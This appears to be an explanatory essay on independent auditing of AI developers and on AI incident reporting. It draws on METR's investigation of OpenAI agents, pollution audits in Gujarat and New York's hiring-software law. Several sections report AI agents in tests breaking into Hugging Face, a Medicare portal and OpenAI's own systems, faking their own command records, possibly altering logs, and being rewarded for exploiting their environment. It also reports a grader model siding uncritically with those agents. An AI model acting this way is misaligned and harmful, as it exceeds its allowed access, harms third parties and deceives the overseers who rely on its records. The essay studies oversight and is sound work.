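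Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of models that could pose systemic risks need to give external evaluators access for testing at no charge, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), though such access can still be shallow.

### What outside evaluators have been allowed to see

METR's access to frontier models has grown since it tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. It did that work under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. OpenAI did not let it fine-tune GPT-4 or test the version released to the public. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asks people not to describe this work as an audit.

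By 2025 the terms were better. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release, and OpenAI supplied the reasoning text and the checklist answers. OpenAI also reviewed METR's report before publication. Sato, a METR employee, said METR had removed details of the checklist, some longer extracts of reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said the cuts had not affected METR's conclusions, and that METR had never meant the report as formal oversight. In early 2026, one of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.

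METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of an outsider's terms of access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, study how the agents had behaved.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They read records of about 1,300 agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models.

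OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit, and the report would have been much weaker if the work had stopped there. The team began with about 80 records that OpenAI selected, and received about 200 more on request. On its second visit, the team took a random sample of messages and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Of 15 messages about the attack, it could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and found that the records covered roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity. OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 records it had chosen with a simple search, and the team traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them.

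Those extra records changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had faked parts of their own records, so that they appeared to run one command while running another. About 7 per cent of the records contained such fakes, all of them small tests. An evaluator who had accepted the first selection would not have known about the fakes or how much was missing.

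Some limits on access remained to the end. The investigators could not query the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves. There was so much text that they had to rely on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of it. That model had powered about 5 per cent of the agents, and the team found that it often sided with the agents uncritically. METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the team.

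OpenAI also decided where the investigation stopped. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as 7 to 13 July. The agreed period formally began on 26 June, but almost all the data came from 7 July or later. Agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and the investigators could not rule out that some had altered the logs during that time.

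The agreement listed seven questions, most of them about what the agents did and why. It left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes was also out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and cut some details of how the main model was trained and used.

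In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one reader complained that the team was far too small and its remit far too narrow. Another wanted the kind of access that US investigators have after an air crash. A third replied that OpenAI had at least let the team return twice when the first data proved insufficient. Both sides have a point, because the investigators learned a great deal that OpenAI's own account could not have established independently, but they did not audit that account. They hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* accurately describes their work as a third-party assessment of the model's behaviour.

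### Researchers who have no contract

Most people who might find a fault in a model, such as academics and hobbyists, will never have on-site access at a developer. They usually have the public product and perhaps some open models to practise on. They often lack permission to test a safeguard properly, because that requires trying to break it, which developers' terms of use commonly forbid. A researcher who succeeds may lose their account and may worry about a lawsuit.

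A safe harbour, which can be a developer's promise or a rule in law, protects researchers who act in good faith. It could reasonably require them to leave other people's data alone, tell the developer what they find and hold back dangerous details until the developer has had time to respond. The protection has to cover account bans as well as lawsuits, because a promise not to sue is of little use to a researcher whom an automated system bans after ten suspicious questions.

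METR has itself benefited from an outsider's testing. In May 2026 it accidentally left open a route to unpublished evaluation data, including some output from private models. METR (2026) says that an independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and that METR closed the route and paid a reward. Hackers were probing METR's systems at about the same time and had tried the same route, apparently without finding the flaw. If the researcher had kept quiet for fear of legal trouble, the hackers would have had more time to find it.

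Independent researchers see much less than auditors under contract, but they can say what they like. Developers run programmes for outside researchers, such as OpenAI's Red-Teaming Network, but Casper and colleagues describe these as support for the company's own evaluations. A safe harbour would protect researchers whom no company had chosen. It could also give cover to someone looking for a way to misuse a model, so the protection should depend on whether the person uses the discovery in good faith, which rules out selling a working attack.

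### Leaks, secrets, cost and delay

Developers' most serious objection to deep access is that an auditor might leak the model's weights or have them stolen. A thief could then run the model without safeguards, and the developer could never recall the weights. Attackers have already targeted one auditor, METR. In March 2026, they stole a password-like key from a server that a METR researcher had set up, and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of computing on public models. The hackers who probed METR's systems in May were possibly seeking access to frontier models. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, and has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems.

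Auditors can avoid much of this risk by never taking the weights away. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that lets auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's computers without being able to copy the model. Auditors could also write their tests on a mock version of the model, and the developer could then run them on the real one. Such interfaces are hard to design because a thief could use some of the numbers an auditor might ask for to reconstruct the weights. For the most sensitive work, Casper and colleagues propose a secure room at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects nuclear sites in person, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. In May 2026, the British security think tank RUSI published a taskforce report on the same problem, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access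 to Frontier AI*.

Trade secrets are harder to protect by keeping auditors on site, because auditors remember what they read. Financial auditors handle this with confidentiality agreements, training and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's employees may be a greater danger than auditors, since rival companies regularly try to recruit those employees.

Secrecy can also hide the information an audit is meant to uncover. The details that OpenAI removed about its internal model's training might have helped explain the agents' behaviour. METR responded by stating at the front of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't see the missing material, but they know that someone who saw it has judged whether it matters. This works only if the auditor is free to say when a removal matters.

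Cost is a weaker objection for the companies that build frontier models. The $400,000 of computing that METR used is a small sum for OpenAI, though it would be a large one for a university department. The staff time may be a bigger burden, since the people best able to answer an auditor's questions are often dealing with the emergency. Staged access reduces both the spending and the staff time, because the auditor starts with the public interface and moves to fine-tuning, weights or records only when checking a claim requires it or an early result looks odd.

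The August investigation went in stages because its first data was inadequate, and OpenAI decided each time whether to allow another stage. Casper and colleagues propose a process in which a developer can object to a particular request and someone other than the developer rules on the objection. Auditors could use the same process to complain when a developer refuses a request.

Staging takes time, and a developer has little to spare when it is about to release a model or has just had an accident. The August investigation took four weeks from the first visit to publication, though the team was on site for only six days. Much of the remaining time went to assembling data and exchanging drafts. Early on, METR asked for a fuller set of records, but OpenAI preferred to continue with the data already available because collecting the records would take too long. It supplied most of them less than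 two weeks later. A developer could shorten the wait by vetting auditors and preparing their tools in advance, but it would have to keep complete logs without knowing which ones an investigation would need.

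## What makes an auditor's findings trustworthy?

An auditor who can see everything may still write a misleading report, to please the client or through lack of skill. Even an honest, skilled auditor can do little with a poor standard. Most evidence on these problems comes from kinds of auditing that predate AI audits, and some of it is very good.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when a company can no longer choose or pay its auditor. The two-year experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, whose High Court had introduced yearly audits for heavily polluting factories in 1996. Under that system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and sent a report to the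 factory and the state regulator.

The formal safeguards were strict. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false readings could lose its certificate. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a thorough audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Auditors and factories both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

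The sample was all 473 factories due for audits in two industrial regions. The researchers put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the rest carried on as before. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers drew each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the result.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
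- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges made the same checks at factories under the old rules. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported with what a second party measured soon afterwards. Their estimates imply roughly these shares of readings within the legal limits:

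| | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements | Falsely reported as within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29% |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80 per cent. Readings in the old reports had also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. For particles from boiler chimneys, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the repeat measurements. Auditors seem to have written down numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they looked too good.

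Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at factories that had not chosen it than at factories that had. The new rules are therefore unlikely to have simply attracted more honest firms.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at factories under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think the regulator's penalties explain this. The regulator responded with a closure warning or a power cut to over 70 per cent of readings more than ten times the limit, but to less than 10 per cent of readings up to one and a half times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a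 serious penalty was likely.

The trial introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. They tentatively estimate costs of about $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300.

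Gujarat later adopted much of the package. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, new guidelines required random assignment of auditors and a second check of their work. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, published by 3ie, which helped fund the trial, reports that the regulator also adopted the fixed fee.

### Applying the design to a few AI developers

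In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms were working in the two regions. Frontier AI has few developers and few qualified auditors, so some parts of the trial's design would transfer better than others.

The payment method is the easiest part to apply to frontier AI auditing. Developers could pay a levy to a public body, which would pay auditors a set fee. The fee has to cover the work, because a price well below the cost of the tests suggests that the auditor isn't running them.

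Random assignment would protect less in a market with few auditors. If only three firms can do the work, all three will audit each developer within a few years. A developer still couldn't dismiss a critical auditor, which is the main benefit, but it could offer a friendly one consulting work or its staff jobs. Guha and colleagues cite research from several industries in which audits were more accurate when the auditor could not sell the client other services and had not grown close to it. In a small market, a ban on side work would have to provide much of the protection that random assignment provided in Gujarat.

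Duflo and colleagues also suggest keeping the same auditor for more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, as a financial auditor does with a company's books. This probably applies to frontier developers. The outside team that studied OpenAI's agents in August 2026 found the faked records only on its third visit.

The threat of losing a certificate would be weaker than in Gujarat. Expelling one of three firms would remove a third of the auditors, and all three would know that the regulator could hardly do without any of them. Smaller penalties, such as lower pay for inaccurate work, would be more believable. A firm in a small market may also have more to lose from a bad reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept this, but they think recent US history shows that reputation does not keep auditors reliable without oversight, even in very concentrated markets.

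Repeat checks would transfer well to AI test results. Suppose an auditor reports 200 results, of which ten are false, and a second team repeats a random fifth of them. Each false result has a one-in-five chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample misses all ten is about 0.8^10, or 11 per cent. The second team would need the same version of the model and the same settings. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the team would also have to allow for honest differences, as the colleges did with pollution that varied from day to day.

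Repeat checks are more necessary in a small market, because audits of five developers can't produce a pattern like the one that revealed the fraud in Gujarat, where hundreds of readings fell just below the limit. But it would be harder to find people to do them. The engineering colleges that did the checks in Gujarat had no business to win or lose, because they never worked as auditors for the factories in the sample. In AI, many people with the necessary skills work for developers or competing auditors, so universities and government testing bodies are the most likely candidates.

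### How a client can shape an honest audit

A company can get a flattering audit from an honest auditor if it can choose the questions or control who reads the answers. Guha and colleagues describe two examples from hiring software, both taken from *Outsider Oversight*.

HireVue, a large seller of AI hiring tools, advertised that its software had passed a civil rights audit by an outside firm, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing. HireVue appears to have severely limited what the firm examined, and it controlled the publicity. Anyone who wanted to read the audit had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so job applicants could not easily find out what it had covered.

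Another seller, Pymetrics, said that a neutral third party had audited its hiring tool. It called this a "collaborative audit" and framed the questions that the auditors asked. Even if all the answers were correct, a company that frames the questions can leave out one it would fail, and the public cannot tell whether it did so from the phrase "audited by a neutral third party".

A company can narrow an audit without paying for it, so a central pool of money would not have solved either problem. The investigators at OpenAI in August 2026 took no fee but also worked within agreed limits. They stated those limits publicly, which HireVue did not do for its audit. An audit is easier to trust if someone other than the client sets its scope and anyone can read the full list of questions.

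### Whether two auditors would agree

An independent auditor can still do the job badly. Guha and colleagues refer to a study in which health inspectors assessing identical conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about whether to cite a major violation. The restaurants had neither chosen nor bribed the inspectors, but their results still depended heavily on which inspector visited.

The study is by Daniel Ho, who also co-wrote the article with Guha. Beginning in 2014, he and his colleagues ran a randomised trial with the food safety staff of King County, which includes Seattle. They assigned half the inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, each of these inspectors spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading inspections and scored the violations separately.

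Peer review increased the number of violations that inspectors cited. Ho and Becky Elias, who worked for the county's food programme, explained in Stanford Lawyer that the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anything. The lenient inspectors moved closer to the strict ones, which made the group more consistent.

Guha and colleagues count the trial as evidence that training and peer review improve both the consistency and the accuracy of inspections. Inspectors can become more consistent by all learning to make the same mistake, but the conclusion about accuracy is reasonable if the lenient inspectors had been overlooking real violations. That seems more likely than that the strict ones had been inventing them.

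AI auditors will probably disagree more than restaurant inspectors do. An inspector can check a fridge's temperature against the permitted limit, but an AI auditor may have to decide whether a developer searched hard enough for a dangerous ability, and two competent people can easily disagree about that.

The King County method would be easy to copy. Two auditors could independently grade the same 100 conversations for dangerous advice, then compare their grades. If they agreed on only 60, the final count would depend heavily on who did the grading, so the audit report should give the level of agreement. The same comparison would be useful for software graders, because the investigators at OpenAI found that theirs favored the agents.

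### New York's standard for hiring software

New York City's rules on hiring tools show that much can go wrong even after officials have chosen a measure. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require employers to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. An independent auditor must examine the tool every year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

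The audit compares the rates at which the tool selects people of each sex and racial group, much as the 80 per cent rule does. *Null Compliance* calls this a disparate impact audit because it measures only one type of bias, and only for sex and race, so a tool that marked down every applicant over 50 could pass.

Writing the rule for even this narrow test delayed enforcement from January to 5 July 2023. CIO Dive, a trade news site, reports that officials proposed the rule in September 2022, revised it in December after a public hearing, and changed it again after a second hearing in January.

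The final rule also covers fewer employers than the first version. It applies only if an employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. An employer can argue that it isn't covered because its managers always make the final decision. Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote a study of the law, said this gave employers "almost unlimited discretion" to decide whether the law covered them, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024).

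Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals* recounts that researchers checked 267 employers and found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since some may not have used the tools it covers and others may have decided that it didn't apply to them. An outsider can't distinguish these cases from violations, so the low count shows that the law produced little information, but not how many employers ignored it.

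Most of the published audits met the 80 per cent rule. The researchers suspected that employers were posting good results and withholding bad ones, partly because other research suggested that many hiring tools fail the threshold. A published audit that shows discrimination could help an applicant sue, so the researchers thought a company's lawyers might see breaking the audit law as the safer choice.

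In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found that the city had done little to change that calculation. The Comptroller examined two years of enforcement by the city's consumer and worker protection department and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary for employers, reports that the department relied on complaints. But when the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 per cent of their test calls never reached the department.

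The department had also reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, though nobody had yet established that these were violations. The gap is hard to explain by ordinary differences of judgement. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

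Frontier AI has so few developers that a regulator would have less trouble working out whom the rules covered, but it would still have to deal with developers that withhold bad audits. In Gujarat, around 30 per cent of the factories filed no audit in a given year, although the law allowed the regulator to close them for it, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that the dirtiest factories were the ones that didn't file. If nothing prevents this, published audits will make an industry look better than it is. Auditors could send every report straight to the regulator, which could treat a missing report as a failed audit.

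### How fixed a standard should be

New York had problems because there was no audit standard when it passed its law. But *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed standards for AI audits are also harmful, because they multiply, contradict one another and soon go out of date. In less than a year, for example, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new underlying model and the ability to interpret and create images. An audit standard written for the original product would have missed most of the new risks.

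People can also put an unchanged model to new uses. In early 2023, programmers released AutoGPT, which ran several copies of a language model together to carry out multi-step plans. Earlier audits had not tested for this because nobody had done it. Manheim and colleagues therefore want a permanent board that keeps revising the standards. They also want auditors to examine the finished product, how a company develops its models, and whether its staff take safety seriously.

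A board that kept revising its rules could leave developers waiting indefinitely to learn what an audit had to contain. Precise rules also protect auditors from pressure by giving clients less room to argue. Guha and colleagues cite research on Belgian financial audits in which a rules-based approach reduced errors and made auditors more independent.

Accountancy has one set of standards for what a company must report and another for how an auditor must check it, as Guha and colleagues explain. In AI, the list of dangerous abilities to test for will need frequent changes, but the rules for auditors, such as keeping full records, declaring other income from the client and having a colleague repeat part of the work, should last much longer. A standards body could set these rules now and leave the list of tests open to revision.

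The rules for auditors would also have to specify which changes to a model require a new audit. Guha and colleagues warn that requiring an audit after every update would be unworkable and might discourage companies from making quick repairs.

### Who checks the auditors

Guha and colleagues suggest the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as a model for AI. The board is a non-profit corporation with five members, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, supervises it. The board's inspectors review a selection of audits by its registered firms.

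Guha and colleagues give an expected deficiency rate of 40 per cent for audits the board reviewed in 2022. If that rate held across all of the more than 800 audits reviewed that year, about 320 had deficiencies. Critics who think the board is too lenient cite this figure and call for harsher penalties. Accounting firms complain that the board punishes technicalities and slows their work without improving it. The high rate fits either complaint, since it could come from careless auditors or fussy inspectors.

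The rate shows that registration and regular inspection don't make every audit sound. It doesn't show that 40 per cent of the companies' accounts were wrong, because an auditor can do too little checking on accounts that happen to be right. The rate will also be higher than the industry average if inspectors choose the audits they expect to be worst.

Above all, the rate can't show whether oversight works, because it doesn't measure how bad the audits would have been without the board. That requires comparisons, and Guha and colleagues cite several studies in which the board's inspections improved audit quality, in the United States and abroad.

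The Gujarat trial suggests that an AI version of the board could be improved by repeating some of the auditors' tests, as well as reading the files for most audits. An auditor's files can reveal that a test was poorly documented or missing. The engineering colleges could catch a well-documented reading that was false, because they went back to the factory and measured the pollution again.

### The profession in 2026

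According to Guha and colleagues, US accountants took several decades to become a profession, and their self-regulation still failed to prevent the Enron scandal. Auditors of frontier models are at a much earlier stage. Much of the best-documented work comes from small non-profit groups such as METR. Commercial firms, which Guha and colleagues call a "cottage industry", audit narrower products such as hiring tools.

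Some companies have helped create the demand for audits. Pymetrics released a free auditing tool and then hired a political strategy firm, Tusk Strategies, to lobby for New York's law. The campaign recruited seven co-sponsors for the bill and a network of local groups to speak in its favour. A company with a tool ready to pass a test has an obvious interest in what the test measures, though this doesn't make the law a bad idea.

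New York's law bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the employer or the seller of the tool, but the employer still hires the auditor, which is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. METR's work at OpenAI was unpaid, which avoided the simplest motive for leniency, but METR still depended on the company for computing and access. Even an unpaid evaluator has some reason to avoid offending a company whose permission it needs for its next investigation.

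Standards are still being drafted in many areas. The international bodies ISO and IEC have worked together on AI standards since 2017, but standards bodies were still far from agreeing on many of the measures an auditor would need when Guha and colleagues wrote in 2024. With the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2026, readers would at least know how much confidence to place in an audit. States have begun to pass laws on auditing, with an audit duty in Illinois and a registry of auditors in California, while the profession is still working out what a competent audit of a frontier model involves.

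## Why collect reports from users as well as developers?

A developer can report only the failures it knows about. Some of these are failures that nobody else can see, but people outside the company are the first to see many others. Each group also has its own reasons to report failures or keep quiet.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues for a system that requires reports from the main AI developers and accepts voluntary ones from everybody else. Three of its four authors also wrote the article with Guha, so the paper develops that article's argument and does not independently confirm it. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), by the Georgetown University researchers Dixon and Frase, reached a similar conclusion after comparing reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity.

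### Who sees which failures

Developers see what happens in training and internal tests, before a model has users. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which OpenAI's agents increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and some were rewarded for it. No outsider could have seen this. A developer might report such a problem so that other companies can look for it, but a report can also bring lawsuits, inspections and bad publicity.

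Companies tend to exploit gaps in reporting rules. Wei and Heim cite research on US state laws that excused companies from reporting a data breach if the stolen data were encrypted. Companies relied on the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. Researchers could measure this effect because consumers had a separate place to complain, which is a reason to collect reports from outsiders even where developers must file their own.

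A business that builds on a model may be the first to notice that an update has changed it. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot starts confusing two medicines the morning after the developer replaces the underlying model. The pharmacy may get a dozen complaints that morning, while the developer sees only normal traffic. The pharmacy will probably tell the developer, because it wants the problem fixed, but it has less reason to tell a public body, since its own name is on the product.

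Users know what happened after the conversation ended. A developer's logs might contain a chatbot's advice about painkillers, but not the vomiting that followed. Most users who complain go to the company they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81 per cent of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26 per cent to the manufacturer and 10 per cent to a government agency. A government form for AI would therefore probably miss most complaints unless companies also had to pass on the serious ones they received. Some developers have no form for reporting harm, and the existing forms do not always include a question about what the harm was.

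Some people harmed by an AI system never used it. Dixon and Frase recount how a fake AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down US share prices in 2023. Patients have sued over insurance claims that AI systems allegedly refused in error. These people have a strong reason to report because they bear the loss, but they may not know that AI was involved. A patient can't tell from a refusal letter which model, if any, assessed the claim.

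Researchers find weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. They usually want credit and a fix, but may not report them because they fear being sued or banned from the product.

Employees can see how a company responds to its own warnings, such as when a manager dismisses an alert that an engineer thinks is serious. According to Wei and Heim, fear of being identified and punished is a main reason individuals don't report, and it persists even in anonymous systems. US aviation reduces this fear by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collect voluntary reports from aviation staff and remove identifying details. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. A similar scheme for US railways did much worse because only 23 of about 800 companies took part.

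Evidence from other industries suggests that outsiders supply a minority of reports. By one estimate, manufacturers file about 90 per cent of the reports in the central US database for drug and device problems. In a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added details to another 7 per cent that someone else had also filed. These shares don't measure how useful the reports were. Bird strikes are also easier to notice than bad advice from a chatbot because they usually leave a mark on the plane.

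### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack shows that different parties can each hold part of the evidence. The dates below come from Axios and from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI staff saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission | OpenAI |
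| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert connected with the board, and on-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI |
| 8 July | The main attack began | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaked | Hugging Face detected it at about this time, but couldn't identify the attacker |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data | OpenAI knew of the attack but not of its own part in it |
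| 19 July | An internal tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI admitted responsibility | The public |

A reporting channel for outsiders would have changed nothing before the attack reached Hugging Face, because only OpenAI could see the warnings in May and June. OpenAI has conceded that some of them could have led to an earlier response. An employee could have reported them to a public body, or a law could have required OpenAI to report them as near misses. But OpenAI's on-call staff, who knew the test far better than any official would, investigated the June alert and let the agents continue. An official reading a short summary might well have done the same.

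A reporting channel could have helped once Hugging Face had detected the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company had told law enforcement and still did not know which model was behind the intrusion. The company's log of more than 17,000 events recorded what the agents did but not who was running them. OpenAI could search its own agents' activity but did not know it needed to. A reporting body in contact with every frontier developer could have sent each one the times and targets of the attack and asked it to check whether its agents were involved.

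An answer by 17 July would have come three days before OpenAI's own discovery. It might also have limited the damage at OpenAI, because on 19 July the company's agents started another break-in and eventually gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems.

This assumes that OpenAI would have searched properly. It had heard about the attack by 17 July but asked only whether its own data were safe. Even in August, the records it first assembled for METR's team left out most of the agents' activity. A hurried search in July could have found nothing and wrongly cleared the company.

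Circulating the report might still have helped other developers. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during tests. An earlier warning from OpenAI might have prompted them to look sooner.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June US time (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent read non-public material, including aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, and the government called the impact relatively minor.

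The delay before anyone told the government caused more anger than the damage did. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out day by day, allow the delay to be divided up:

| Period in 2026, Australian time | Length | Who knew of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
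| 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | OpenAI, whose email lay unread at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 to 19 September | Eight days | Services Australia, then other security officials and ministers |

OpenAI's email therefore arrived 83 days after the breach. Counting from the US date of the breach to the Australian date of the email gives the figure of 84.

In the first period, no one outside OpenAI was in a position to report the breach, because no patient had been harmed and Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

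One possible exception is another health agency, from which the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data before it turned to the Medicare portal. If that agency had spotted the attempt and reported it as a near miss, others could have checked their own systems. But Australia's deputy prime minister described the agent's contact with that agency's site as entirely normal, so staff there may have had little to spot.

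OpenAI knew by 12 August at the latest and could have told the government then. It said it spent the wait "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Kwon told the hearing that the company had since learned to notify people even when its information was incomplete. Wei and Heim suggest that developers report the most serious incidents in phases, filing a short notice soon after discovery and adding the details later. A duty to report this way would have shortened the second period, but a reporting form for the public would not have affected it.

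The government was responsible for the delay after 10 September. OpenAI had written to an address that Services Australia provided for security tip-offs from the public, and staff found the message in a daily check the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute first heard about it on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the way OpenAI had notified the government unacceptable. But OpenAI had used the agency's own channel for outsiders, and a member of the public who reported the same weakness would probably have waited just as long for someone to read the message.

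Neither case strongly supports collecting reports from ordinary users, because both involved agents in internal tests. A victim's report could have helped in one of them, but in the other nearly everything depended on the developer. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents, and has been spending over $500,000 a day reviewing its records for more. The developer's logs will usually be the main evidence for incidents like these.

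### Harm to the people who use a product

Users' reports are more valuable when the harm depends on who receives the model's answer. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew Tessa, a chatbot designed to give healthy eating tips, after it reportedly gave advice that could harm the people it was meant to help. Dixon and Frase note that its developers had not expected it to give such advice. A person with an eating disorder, or a worried relative, would be more likely to recognise the danger than someone reading the logs, who might see ordinary diet advice.

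Other cases have reached the public through the courts. Gailmard and colleagues cite a lawsuit reported in 2024 that alleged a chatbot had hinted to a child that he should kill his parents for limiting his screen time. A parent can notice a change in a child's behaviour that no company monitors. But a lawsuit requires a lawyer and a harm serious enough to justify the expense, and the allegation may remain unproven for years. The court decides one family's claim, so nobody in the case has to find out how many other children received similar messages.

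Road safety offers a comparison, though driving software is a much narrower kind of AI than a frontier model. The US road safety regulator has investigated crashes linked to Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Dixon and Frase report that the number of such crashes rose significantly from 2019 to 2023 and passed 736. That total doesn't show that Autopilot caused the crashes, and calculating a crash rate would require knowing how far people drove with the system on. But it showed the regulator that the problem was much larger than a few isolated accidents, which no single lawsuit could have done.

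### What public databases collect and miss

Volunteers and non-profit groups already keep public records of AI failures. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020, consists mostly of news reports that people send in. Editors check the reports and group them by incident. By September 2023 it held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents. A similar collection, AIAAIC, had more than 1,100 entries in July 2023, though it covers controversies as well as incidents. Two smaller projects record weaknesses in AI systems and lawsuits about AI, and the OECD runs a monitor that searches the news for incidents.

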